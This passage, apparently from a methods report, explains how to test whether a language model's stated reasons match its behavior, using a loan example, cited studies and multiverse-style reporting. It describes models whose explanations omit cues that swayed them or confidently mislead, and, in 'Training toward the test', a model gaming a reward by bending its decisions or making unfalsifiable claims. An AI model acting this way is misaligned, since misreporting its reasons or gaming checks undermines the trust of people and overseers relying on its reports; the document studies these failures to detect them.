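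The form also has no field for "mainly", so it lost that part of the original claim. To recover it, the tester could ask for a separate row for each factor and compare the stated effects. Another row could limit the effect of any other change: "No other single change would alter the approval rate by more than 20 points." Leaving contract work out of the loan model's rationale would then imply that switching to a permanent job changes the rate by at most 20 points, which the actual 50-point effect refutes.

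A completed form is a new statement by the model, so it can't show what the original sentence meant. To find out whether its existing letters mislead applicants, the bank still has to test those letters.

### Edits that would change the answer

Of the fields in the form, researchers have studied the size of the change most. They ask a model to edit an input so that its own answer would change. For example, a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a man with a blood pressure of 135 might give 110 as a value at which it would have predicted a low risk. The tester can check this self-generated counterfactual by giving the model the edited input in a new conversation.

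An edit should change the model's answer, and it should be minimal, meaning that no smaller edit would change it. The loan model could easily meet the first requirement by writing that it would approve the applicant at an income of a million, which is probably true but tells her almost nothing. A minimal edit gives two predictions to test, that the answer changes at the stated income and that it doesn't change below it. If the refusal rate falls in a straight line between the tested incomes, it crosses 50% at about 52,000. An answer of 40,000 would be a smaller edit, but the model would still decline her about three quarters of the time.

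Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured both properties. (Mayne also led the later study of 18 models' rationales.) They built three small datasets on incomes, house prices and heart disease that contained every combination of two to four features, and had seven models answer every case. They therefore knew the smallest edit that would change each answer, and could calculate how far a model's own edit overshot it:

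$$\text{excess distance} = d(x, x') - d(x, x^*)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the model's edit, $x^*$ is the smallest edit that works, and $d$ is a distance scaled so that the two most different inputs are 1 apart. If the loan data covered only incomes from 20,000 to 100,000, an edit to 64,000 would overshoot the boundary by 12,000 out of 80,000, or 0.15.

| | Asked for an edit that works | Asked for the smallest edit that works |
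|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the answer, income data, average of seven models | 97.1% | 36.3% |
| Edits that were exactly the smallest possible, all models and datasets | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Excess distance of o3's working edits (income, house prices, heart disease) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |

When OpenAI's o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, 46% of the time. That choice changes the prediction but doesn't show at what point it crosses $1.5 million. When the models had to make the smallest change that would alter a prediction, they usually changed too little to alter it.

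Mayne and colleagues ruled out unstable answers as the cause of the failures, because 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed edits on the income data also failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. They also ruled out poor arithmetic, at least for the reasoning models, which almost always identified the nearest of four candidate inputs. The reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 70B point to another cause. None of the 30 that the researchers read included an attempt to predict the model's own answer to the edited input, and they were often written as if some other model would judge the edit. Instructing the model to predict its own answers step by step raised the share of working edits only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

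These models date from 2025 or earlier, and their success did not clearly depend on their general ability. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a strong effect of size in ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, tested on film reviews and pairs of sentences. The share of edits that changed the model's answer rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size.

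The tasks may explain the difference. Replacing "terrible" with "great" in a film review will change the answer of almost any competent model, so a larger model can succeed because it understands reviews better, even if it knows no more about itself. A model needs to know its own behavior to guess the exact age at which it starts to predict a high income. Kalyvas and colleagues also measured only how close each edit stayed to the original text. They did not claim that it was the smallest edit that would work, which nobody can establish when the input could be any text. A tester could give the same edits to a different model to separate knowledge of the task from self-knowledge. If the edits change that model's answers just as often, they are little evidence that the model that wrote them knows its own behavior.

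### Reported weights

The tester could also replace "mainly" with a number by asking the model how heavily it weighs each factor, then comparing the reply with the weights that its decisions imply. When common sense suggests the right weights, a match is hard to interpret because the model could be guessing. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by giving models preferences that nobody could guess.

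They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between condos. The options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each character had random weights between −100 and 100 for them. The character chose the option with the higher total:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i a_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight for attribute $i$ and $a_i$ is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that different units are comparable. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then used thousands of new choices to estimate the weights each model was using, and asked the model to report those weights in separate conversations. In a second round, they trained the models on examples of correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half.

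| Correlation between reported and used weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guessing the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences the model already had | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Preferences the model already had, after practice at reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The first two rows show that the models could report something about their decisions that common sense could not supply. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reported weights account for only about 29% of the variation in the real ones, so any single report could be far off. Practice raised this share to about 55%. The highest correlation Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

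The last two rows are weaker evidence of self-knowledge. They cover the preferences of new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, and the weights weren't random, so common sense could have helped the models with both the choices and the reports. Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Training on the choices might simply have made them tend to describe those choices correctly.

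Testers also need to know the scale of the weights to make predictions from them. If the loan model reports a weight of 60 for income and 40 for contract work, the tester needs to know what range of incomes the 60 refers to, because whether a raise matters more than contract work depends on the size of the raise. A format that asks for weights also needs a field for the change each weight represents.

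### Measured importance put into words

The tester can also ignore the model's own explanation, measure which parts of the input affected its answer, and put the result into a fixed sentence. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a follow-up to the same researchers' work on edited questions, compared such sentences with free prose. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. An attribution method, which alters parts of a passage and records how the answer changes, ranked the sentences and words by influence. A template then turned the top result into a statement such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the sentence itself.

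GPT-5 mini acted as the simulator and predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation given to the simulator | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Template with the top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
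| Template with the top sentence and its top words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Measured evidence rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Template with the top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

The stiff template did much better than GPT-4o mini's fluent rewrite, even though both used the same kind of measured evidence. A list of influential words did not help. For the loan, this suggests that "contract" or "32,000" alone would help a reader less than the whole line of the application containing it.

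But the best format was free prose, which counts against any general rule that structure helps. This result also conflicts with older results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, where chains of thought had no consistent advantage over post-hoc explanations. Leakage may explain some of the advantage here. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the new question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model had already written in its chain of thought that the passage doesn't mention that office, so the simulator hardly needed to understand the model to predict that it would give no answer.

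Much of the help was not specific to the model either. Llama's chains of thought raised the accuracy of predictions about the other two models by 18.2 points on average, while those models' own chains raised it by 20.3. About the same proportion of the gain remained when Mayne's later study swapped rationales between model families.

### Reasons written as programs

A program is the most testable format for a rationale, because a computer can work out what it implies for any input. In *Logic-LM* (2023), a language model translates a logic problem into symbols, a separate program called a solver derives the answer, and a last step turns the answer back into words. If the translation is correct, the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful, because the solver's steps produced the answer.

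The translation still requires choosing between the possible readings that make prose hard to test. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) translates "Every dumpus is not red", a sentence about made-up animals, as a rule that no dumpus is red, although it could also mean that not every dumpus is red. It translates "Tumpuses are red", a generic, as a rule without exceptions. Both choices suit a logic puzzle. But if a translator treated "low incomes are risky" the same way, the solver would apply a universal rule without reporting an error, even though the rationale may have described only a tendency.

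Using a model's stated reason to make decisions also changes the system. Suppose the loan model writes the rule "approve if income is at least 48,000" and the bank then decides applications by that rule. The rule now describes the bank's decisions perfectly, but it has replaced the model that turned the applicant down. That model declined her 60% of the time at an income of 48,000, while the rule would always approve her. To test whether the rule describes the model, the bank has to keep using the model to make decisions and compare them with the rule's predictions.

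If the model writes a new rule for every applicant, the program shows how the rule led to the decision but not why the model chose that rule. The model might set the threshold at 48,000 for permanent employees and 70,000 for contract workers without mentioning contracts in either program. To detect this, the tester would have to change the contract type and see whether the threshold changes, which is the same test as before but measures the threshold instead of a refusal rate. Using one rule for everyone avoids this problem, and the bank may well prefer it, but the bank would then no longer need the model's rationales.

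### Training models to answer claims about themselves

Models fill in such formats badly by default, so researchers have tried training them. CHIVE, the system that looks for odd behavior and edits prompts to find the cause, also produces training data. Each of its claims predicts that an edit will change a behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues put these claims into a fixed format that also gives the original rate. For the loan, a claim might be that raising the income to 64,000 would change the 90% refusal rate by at least 30 points. The format doesn't specify whether the rate would rise or fall. In this example it could only fall, since a 90% rate can't rise by 30 points. But if the model refused half the time, it could correctly answer "yes" while wrongly predicting that the higher income would lead to more refusals.

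They trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to answer "yes" or "no" to tens of thousands of such claims about their own behavior. They trained separate copies to write open-ended explanations that listed causes and the experiments supporting them. Claude Opus had investigated Qwen3-8B, while Qwen3.5-397B had investigated itself.

Yes-or-no training improved both models on investigations they hadn't seen, including ones from a different source of prompts. The trained models came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations and answered the same questions. They also improved on claims that the researchers' filter had rejected for having a vague cause. On those claims, the trained models scored about 0.85 and Opus between 0.81 and 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model may be able to predict the effect of an edit even when nobody can state the cause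 clearly.

The open-ended explanations did worse. Five simulators, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, predicted the results of edits with and without them. Before training, the explanations made no difference. After training, they helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, which had been predicting well from the conversation alone. The explanations contained confident, specific counterfactuals that were highly testable but often wrong, and these led the strong simulators to abandon correct predictions.

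Both kinds of training also faced planted cues, which neither had included. The models had to recognize whether a suggested answer or a user's stated opinion had changed their reply. These accuracies are calculated from the published error rates, and guessing would get 50%:

| Accuracy on whether the cue mattered | Yes-or-no, before training | After | Explanation, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
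| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 76% | 52% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 55% | 64% | 59% | 68% |

The smaller model improved only in the yes-or-no format. After training, its explanations named the user's opinion as the cause in 84% of the cases where that opinion had changed its reply and in 82% of the cases where it hadn't. The larger model improved by the same amount in both formats and was slightly more accurate in its explanations. In the yes-or-no format, it answered "yes" too rarely, identifying only 11% of the cases where the user's opinion had changed its reply, though it had no false positives. Karvonen and colleagues note that it ranked the cases better than its accuracy suggests, so a lower threshold for "yes" would have helped.

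The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format. In the yes-or-no task, the tester supplies an edit for the model to judge, while in the other task the model has to find the cause itself, which is harder and more useful. The training answers also differed in quality, since the yes-or-no labels came from measurements while the explanations were an investigator's account and could be partly wrong. Karvonen and colleagues found no consistent difference between a report with headed sections and a plain paragraph, so headings alone don't make a model's account more accurate.

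The training also did not reveal private self-knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen's behavior as well as Qwen did, and vice versa. A bank that needs only accurate predictions could therefore have one model fill in forms about another.

### Numbers without a basis, and causes without a field

A model will fill in a compulsory field whether or not it has any basis for the entry. An applicant who reads "at least 48,000" will reasonably assume that 48,000 is a real threshold, when the model may have just picked a round number. This false precision is the best argument for leaving rationales in prose. But a reader who turns the prose into a prediction also has to make up a number, and the applicant never sees it. A number on the form at least comes from the model, and a scoring rule can penalize errors in it.

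The tester can also have the model fill in the form 30 times. If the threshold is always near 48,000, the model's claim is stable, though it may still be false. If the threshold ranges from 40,000 to 90,000, the single figure on the applicant's letter is mostly noise. The form should let the model leave a field blank, as long as the tester reports how often that happens.

Some causes don't fit the fields. CHIVE found that the two parameter names in `randomNum(max, min)` together caused Gemma to misread it. Gemma gave the right range about 13% of the time with both names, 83% when the agent replaced only `max`, and 93% when it replaced only `min`. A form with room for one factor would record only one of the names and omit its dependence on the other. The loan form would fail in the same way if a low income counted heavily only for contract workers. A field for combinations would cover such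 cases, and a free-text field could hold any other causes. Someone would have to interpret the free text, but it would be a smaller part of the rationale, and frequent use of the field would show that the form needs changing.

### When the form changes the answer

Asking for structure can change what the model writes. Kalyvas and colleagues had the model name the key evidence for its answer before it edited the text. The edits became smaller, and more of them fell on words that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the model's answer less often, which made them worse predictions. Kalyvas and colleagues suspect that the edits reflected the prompt more than the model's reasons. A plain request in the same conversation as the original answer usually produced the most reliable edits.

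Asking for the form can also change the decision. If the loan model has to complete the form before it decides, the form becomes part of its reasoning, and it might more often approve an applicant it usually declines. The tester can check this by running the application 30 times with the form and 30 times without. If the refusal rates differ, the forms don't describe how the bank's model behaves in normal use, unless the bank adopts the form for every application. Asking for the form after the decision doesn't change that decision, but the model may then fill it in with whatever sounds like a good defense.

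Training a model to describe its behavior can also change that behavior, in which case the training answers describe an earlier version of the model. Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent this in Qwen3-8B by penalizing it during training for departing from its original responses in ordinary conversation. Its behavior stayed almost the same, but it didn't get any better at predicting the effects of edits.

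### Training toward the test

A bank that rewards a loan model for accurate forms wants the model to learn to predict its decisions better. But the model could also earn the reward by changing its decisions to match its forms. For example, it could start approving people at 48,000 because its forms give that figure. The bank might welcome the consistency, but it would have changed its lending policy by accident. The tester can detect this by comparing the refusal rates before and after training.

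The model could also learn to make claims that are hard to get wrong. The easiest way is to propose an edit far past the boundary, like o3's largest house. The score should therefore check both that the answer changes at the stated income and that it doesn't change just below it. The tester can also choose some of the edits, as CHIVE does, so that the model can't avoid the difficult ones.

A model may still learn little beyond the questions it trains on. Hase and Potts's training on planted cues, for example, failed to carry over to generic questions. Training should therefore leave out some kinds of edits entirely, so that they can be used for testing. If the model trains on changes to income and contract type, its forms should also be tested on predicting what happens when the applicant asks for a smaller loan.

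## How the tester's choices move the verdict, and how to report them all

Even when a model fills in a form with exact numbers, the tester has to choose how many runs to collect and how large an error to allow. A rationale in prose leaves many more choices open. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) calls such choices researcher degrees of freedom. They are decisions about which data to collect, exclude, combine and compare, and each usually has several defensible answers.

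"False-Positive Psychology" describes a real experiment that appeared to show that listening to a song made people younger. Undergraduates listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental. The Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, based on birth dates and after an adjustment for their fathers' ages. The difference was statistically significant. The paper's first account of the experiment was truthful but didn't disclose the choices that had produced the result.

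Simmons and colleagues also simulated experiments with no real effect, where 5% of tests should be significant by chance. They modeled four common choices researchers make, such as measuring two outcomes instead of one, or adding ten people per group if the first result wasn't significant. Each choice alone raised the rate of false findings to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 61%.

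A tester's choices can move the verdict even when the tester doesn't intend to mislead. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that most researchers run a single sensible test rather than running many and reporting the best one, but that they would have run a different sensible test if the data had looked different.

A careful tester could do this with the loan model. After seeing that approvals start at 64,000, the tester might reason that a lender would want an income of about three times the loan, and compare only an application with that income to the original. But if approvals had started at 48,000, raising the income by half would have seemed just as sensible, and the rationale would still have passed.

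Gelman and Loken add that these hidden choices would matter much less with large effects, large samples and little noise. A tester can often get close to those conditions by running the model more times. But when a rationale is vague, the choices also change which claim the tester is testing, so two testers with unlimited runs could still reach opposite verdicts.

### Which way each choice pushes

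Most choices in a rationale test tend to push the verdict in a predictable direction.

| Choice | Makes the rationale look more faithful | Makes it look less faithful | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading of the claim | "Income contributed" | "Only the ratio of loan to income mattered" | A stricter claim rules out more results |
| Factors the rationale omits | Silence claims nothing | Silence denies any influence | Some omitted factor nearly always has an effect |
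| Reader's standard for a cue | Mentioning it is enough | The rationale must give it as a reason | Models may mention a cue and then claim to have reasoned independently |
| Hedges | A wide range for "probably" | The reader drops "probably" | A wide range contains most results, while one exception refutes a certainty |
| Edit to a stated factor | Large | Small | A large edit is more likely to change the answer |
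| New inputs | Close to the original | Far from it | Distant inputs depend on facts that the rationale lacks |
| Selection of inputs | Only those the simulator gets wrong on its own | All of them | A rationale can't spoil a prediction that was already wrong |
| Simulator | Weak | Strong | A strong simulator needs less help |
| Baseline for the gain | Leaves out the model's first answer | Includes it | The first answer alone helps to predict the others |
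| "Cannot tell", when scoring precision | Dropped | Counted as wrong | Vague rationales lead to more abstentions |
| Runs, when the rationale denies an influence | Few | Many | A small sample often misses the influence |

Some of these choices move the verdict the opposite way in other tests. A large edit improves the verdict on a rationale that cites the edited factor and worsens it for one that omits the factor. Counting "cannot tell" as wrong lowers precision, but it raised the gains Hong and Roth measured, because their simulators gave that answer more often without the rationale.

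Even two options for each of the 11 choices would give 2,048 versions of the test. A company testing its own model might find the options in the second column more natural, while a critic might prefer those in the third, and both could sincerely defend every choice. Simmons and colleagues cite a large literature on how people interpret ambiguous information in their own favor.

### Nine verdicts on one sentence

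The loan results are enough for a small example with two choices: how much to raise the income, and what the rationale claims about it. The tester considers three possible claims:

- Income contributed to the refusal. The raise must lower the share of refusals by at least 15 points.
- Income was decisive. After the raise, the model must decline less than half the time.
- Income was the main factor. The raise must lower refusals by more than the 50 points that a permanent job does.

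| Claim (invented data) | Income 38,000 | Income 48,000 | Income 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributed | Fails (drop of 10) | Passes (drop of 30) | Passes (drop of 70) |
| Decisive | Fails (80% declined) | Fails (60% declined) | Passes (20% declined) |
| Main factor | Fails (10 against 50) | Fails (30 against 50) | Passes (70 against 50) |

Four of the nine combinations support the rationale, and three of those four use an income of 64,000. The rationale passes on every reading at that income and fails on every reading at 38,000, so the bank and a critic could each truthfully report the verdict they preferred by testing only one income.

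The full table shows that the three readings give different verdicts at 48,000 and the same verdict at each of the other two incomes. The bank and its critic would therefore gain little by arguing about whether income was "decisive" or merely "contributed". They need to agree on how large a raise would be enough, according to the sentence.

The tester can also report the income at which each reading's verdict changes. If the refusal rate follows a straight line between the tested incomes, the rationale starts to pass at about 40,500 on the "contributed" reading, 52,000 on the "decisive" reading and 56,000 on the "main factor" reading. These figures depend much less on which incomes the tester tried, and they are more useful to an applicant than any of the nine verdicts.

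### Running every reasonable combination

The table is a small multiverse analysis, which means running every reasonable combination of choices and reporting all the results. Steegen et al. (2016) introduced the term in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. They reanalyzed two studies by other psychologists, who had concluded that fertility affects how religious women are, in opposite directions for single women and women in relationships. The reanalysis had four steps:

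1. List the choices involved in preparing the data, and the reasonable options for each. Steegen et al. found five choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile. Where possible, they took the options from the original researchers' other papers.
2. Combine every option with every other, and remove combinations that contradict themselves. For the first study, this left 120 of 180.
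3. Run the same statistical test on each resulting dataset.
4. Show all the results, and look for the choices that change them.

The original analysis of the first study found a significant effect (p = 0.012), but only 7 of the 120 combinations gave a significant result. In the second, larger study, 88 of 210 did.

Much of the variation in the second study came from one vague answer on the questionnaire. Women could describe themselves as "dating or involved with only one partner", which could mean either single or in a relationship. Steegen et al. point out that a clearer answer option would have removed this choice and cut the two multiverses to 40 and 70 combinations. Making a rationale more specific also leaves the tester fewer choices. If the loan model specifies an income of 48,000 on a form, two of the three columns in the loan table disappear.

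Steegen et al. warn that a multiverse doesn't produce a single value for the strength of the evidence. But they suggest averaging the p-values and treating the average as the result of a hypothetical study with randomly made choices. Similarly, the loan table's four out of nine (44%) is the chance that a tester who picked one combination at random would report that the rationale passed, not the chance that the rationale is true.

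### Specification curves

A specification is one complete combination of choices. In *Specification curve analysis* (2020), Simonsohn and colleagues describe three steps: identifying the specifications that are justified, statistically valid and not redundant, plotting all their results, and testing them jointly. They applied the method to three findings from two papers, one on discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and one on hurricanes with female names. One finding was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all.

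The plot usually shows the results from lowest to highest, with the options that produced each one marked underneath. To put the nine loan verdicts on a common scale, the table below gives the number of percentage points by which each combination passes or fails. For example, the "contributed" claim needs a drop of 15 points, and the drop at an income of 48,000 is 30, so it passes by 15. The last column shows whether 30 runs of each version are enough to rule out chance, using 95% intervals.

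| Margin (invented data) | Income | Claim | Clear after 30 runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 | 38,000 | Main factor | Yes |
| −30 | 38,000 | Decisive | Yes |
| −20 | 48,000 | Main factor | No |
| −10 | 48,000 | Decisive | No |
| −5 | 38,000 | Contributed | No |
| 15 | 48,000 | Contributed | No |
| 20 | 64,000 | Main factor | No |
| 30 | 64,000 | Decisive | Yes |
| 55 | 64,000 | Contributed | Yes |

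Only four of the nine verdicts are clear, two on each side. More runs would probably settle the other five, but the rows would still disagree. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis, separates these two kinds of uncertainty. Chance makes each result uncertain, and statistics can express how much. The spread between combinations comes from the researchers' choices, and a verdict that appears in more combinations isn't more likely to be correct.

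The joint test measures how extreme the whole set of results would be if there were no effect under any specification. With the loan data, the tester could randomly reassign the 120 answers among the four versions (the original and the three raises), recalculate the drops, and repeat this thousands of times. The real drops average 37 points, and shuffling would produce an average at least that large less than once in a thousand tries.

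That result shows that income affects the model's decisions, which few people would have doubted, but not that income was decisive or the main factor. Those claims require an effect of a certain size, so a tester who wants a joint test of such a claim has to compare the results with that size instead of with zero.

### Duplicate and unreasonable cells

A tester can easily manipulate the share of combinations that pass. Suppose one adds incomes of 63,000 and 65,000 to the loan table. These would almost certainly give the same verdicts as 64,000, so the count would rise from 4 of 9 to 10 of 15 with hardly any new information. Another tester could add 33,000 and 34,000, raises that few people would expect to matter, and get 4 of 15. Short and colleagues warn that analyses with many options in common can create a false impression of robustness. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) notes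 that researchers can still add or omit combinations selectively, and proposes crowdsourcing as a remedy.

*A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) examines what makes a choice between options arbitrary. According to Short and colleagues, the paper's answer is that two analyses can both be defensible without being interchangeable. For example, a psychologist might score a memory test by the share of correct answers or by a measure that corrects for a habit of answering "yes". Both scores are common, but they measure different things.

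Del Giudice and Gangestad therefore sort options into equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain before combining them. The tester could sort the loan choices as follows:

- Equivalent: writing the new income as 48,000 a year or 4,000 a month. Both describe the same applicant, so the tester can combine them freely. If the verdict changes, the model is sensitive to the layout of the form.
- Non-equivalent: the three claims about income. Passing as "contributed" is no evidence for "main factor", so they don't belong in one total. Short and colleagues suggest a separate multiverse for each when analyses estimate different things. The loan rationale then passes in two of three cases as "contributed", one of three as "decisive" and one of three as "main factor".
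- Uncertain: the three raises. They are interchangeable only if each is a fair example of "a higher income", and the sentence doesn't settle that. The tester could ask applicants what raise they would expect to be enough, and drop the incomes that hardly anyone names.

The tester should leave out options that are simply worse than others, such as a reader that has already seen the results. Sorting the options into groups also depends on judgment, as Short and colleagues acknowledge, which gives the tester another degree of freedom. But if the tester publishes the reasons for each decision, a critic can move an option to another group and recount.

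### When published tests disagree

Each published test of faithfulness fixes many of these choices, so the same rationales can do well on one test and badly on another. In Siegel and colleagues' study, for example, explanations for common-sense questions did best on the insertion test and worst on the correlation. Many of the rationales in Zaman and Srivastava's study did not mention a hint but passed the test that replaced the rationale with an ellipsis. Both results can be correct, because a model can use what it wrote without mentioning every important influence.

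The companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), applied three readers to the same 10,276 traces, which comes close to a multiverse analysis that varies one choice. In its published rates, the same model scores higher with all three readers in 49 of the 66 pairs formed by the 12 models. With every reader, for instance, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scores higher than every model except Qwen3.5-27B, and Seed-1.6-Flash comes last. In the other 17 pairs, which model looks more faithful depends on the reader.

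Young recommends that researchers use at least two readers and report a range instead of a single rate. This needn't be expensive, since using Claude Sonnet 4 to read all the traces cost $48.99.

It would be clearer to report a rate for each standard than to follow the advice to report a range. Young's example of a range is "69.7%–82.6% depending on classifier stringency", and he describes this spread as measurement uncertainty. But by his own account the readers apply different standards, so the true value doesn't lie between the two figures.

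Two methods can also produce similar totals while disagreeing on individual hints. The pattern matcher and Sonnet differ by only 4.7 points overall but by 43 points on the professor hint. The matcher was more lenient on that hint and stricter on the metadata hint, so the differences partly canceled out.

Because Hong and Roth reported results for all 84 combinations of question type, rationales and simulator, they could see that the best question type varied.

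### Deciding before the results are in

Preregistration means publishing the choices before collecting the data. It prevents a tester from choosing an income after seeing where the approvals start. But Steegen et al. point out that a preregistered result still comes from one combination, and readers can't tell whether another reasonable combination would have reversed it. If one honest tester preregistered the "decisive" claim at 48,000 and another at 64,000, they would reach opposite verdicts. Preregistration and multiverse analysis therefore solve different problems, and Short and colleagues recommend preregistering the multiverse so that nobody can drop unfavorable combinations later.

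Testers will find it hard to write good rules for rationales before reading any. A tester might plan for one reason per rationale and then find that the loan model often gives two that work together. The tester can therefore develop the reader's prompt and the rules for borderline cases on one batch of rationales, freeze them, and then score a held-out batch once.

The second batch also corrects for luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 reader prompts on 50 rationales, and each prompt would rate 60% of rationales faithful in the long run. If their errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be about 73% on average. The winning prompt's score will fall back to about 60% on new rationales. But a second batch can't correct a bias that affects both batches equally. If the tester takes "higher" to mean double in the first batch, the second batch will also contain only doubled incomes.

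In an adversarial collaboration, people who expect opposite results design the test together and agree beforehand what each outcome would mean. The bank might propose an income of 64,000 and the "contributed" claim, while an advocate for applicants proposes 38,000 and the "decisive" claim. They might settle on 48,000 and "decisive". The model declined 60% of the time at that income, so the rationale would fail, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a true rate below 50%. They would need about 200 runs for an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% from 50%.

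This method deals best with bias in the reading, because each side has a reason to object to options that favor the other. But it takes time and a willing opponent, and both sides may overlook the same problem. If they can't agree on one income, they can agree on a list of incomes and preregister the full table.

### What to report

Simmons and colleagues' own remedy was mainly disclosure. Among other things, they ask researchers to decide in advance when to stop collecting data, to report every condition they ran, and to give the results with and without any data they excluded. They admit that this won't stop deliberate deception. For a test of a rationale, a minimum report would contain:

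1. The rationale word for word, with the prompt that produced it.
2. The precise claim under test, the other readings that the tester considered, and the result that would have refuted each.
3. The name, version and full prompt of every model that acted as reader or simulator, and how often the reader agreed with a second reader or with people.
4. The input class, the method for making inputs, and every edit that the tester ran, including discarded ones.
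5. The number of runs per input, the temperature, the dates and the rule for stopping.
6. The number of "cannot tell" answers, and the score with and without them.
7. For a simulator, its accuracy without the rationale as well as with it.
8. Which choices the tester made before seeing any results, and which afterwards.
9. The verdict and its interval for every reasonable combination of choices, in a separate table for each reading.
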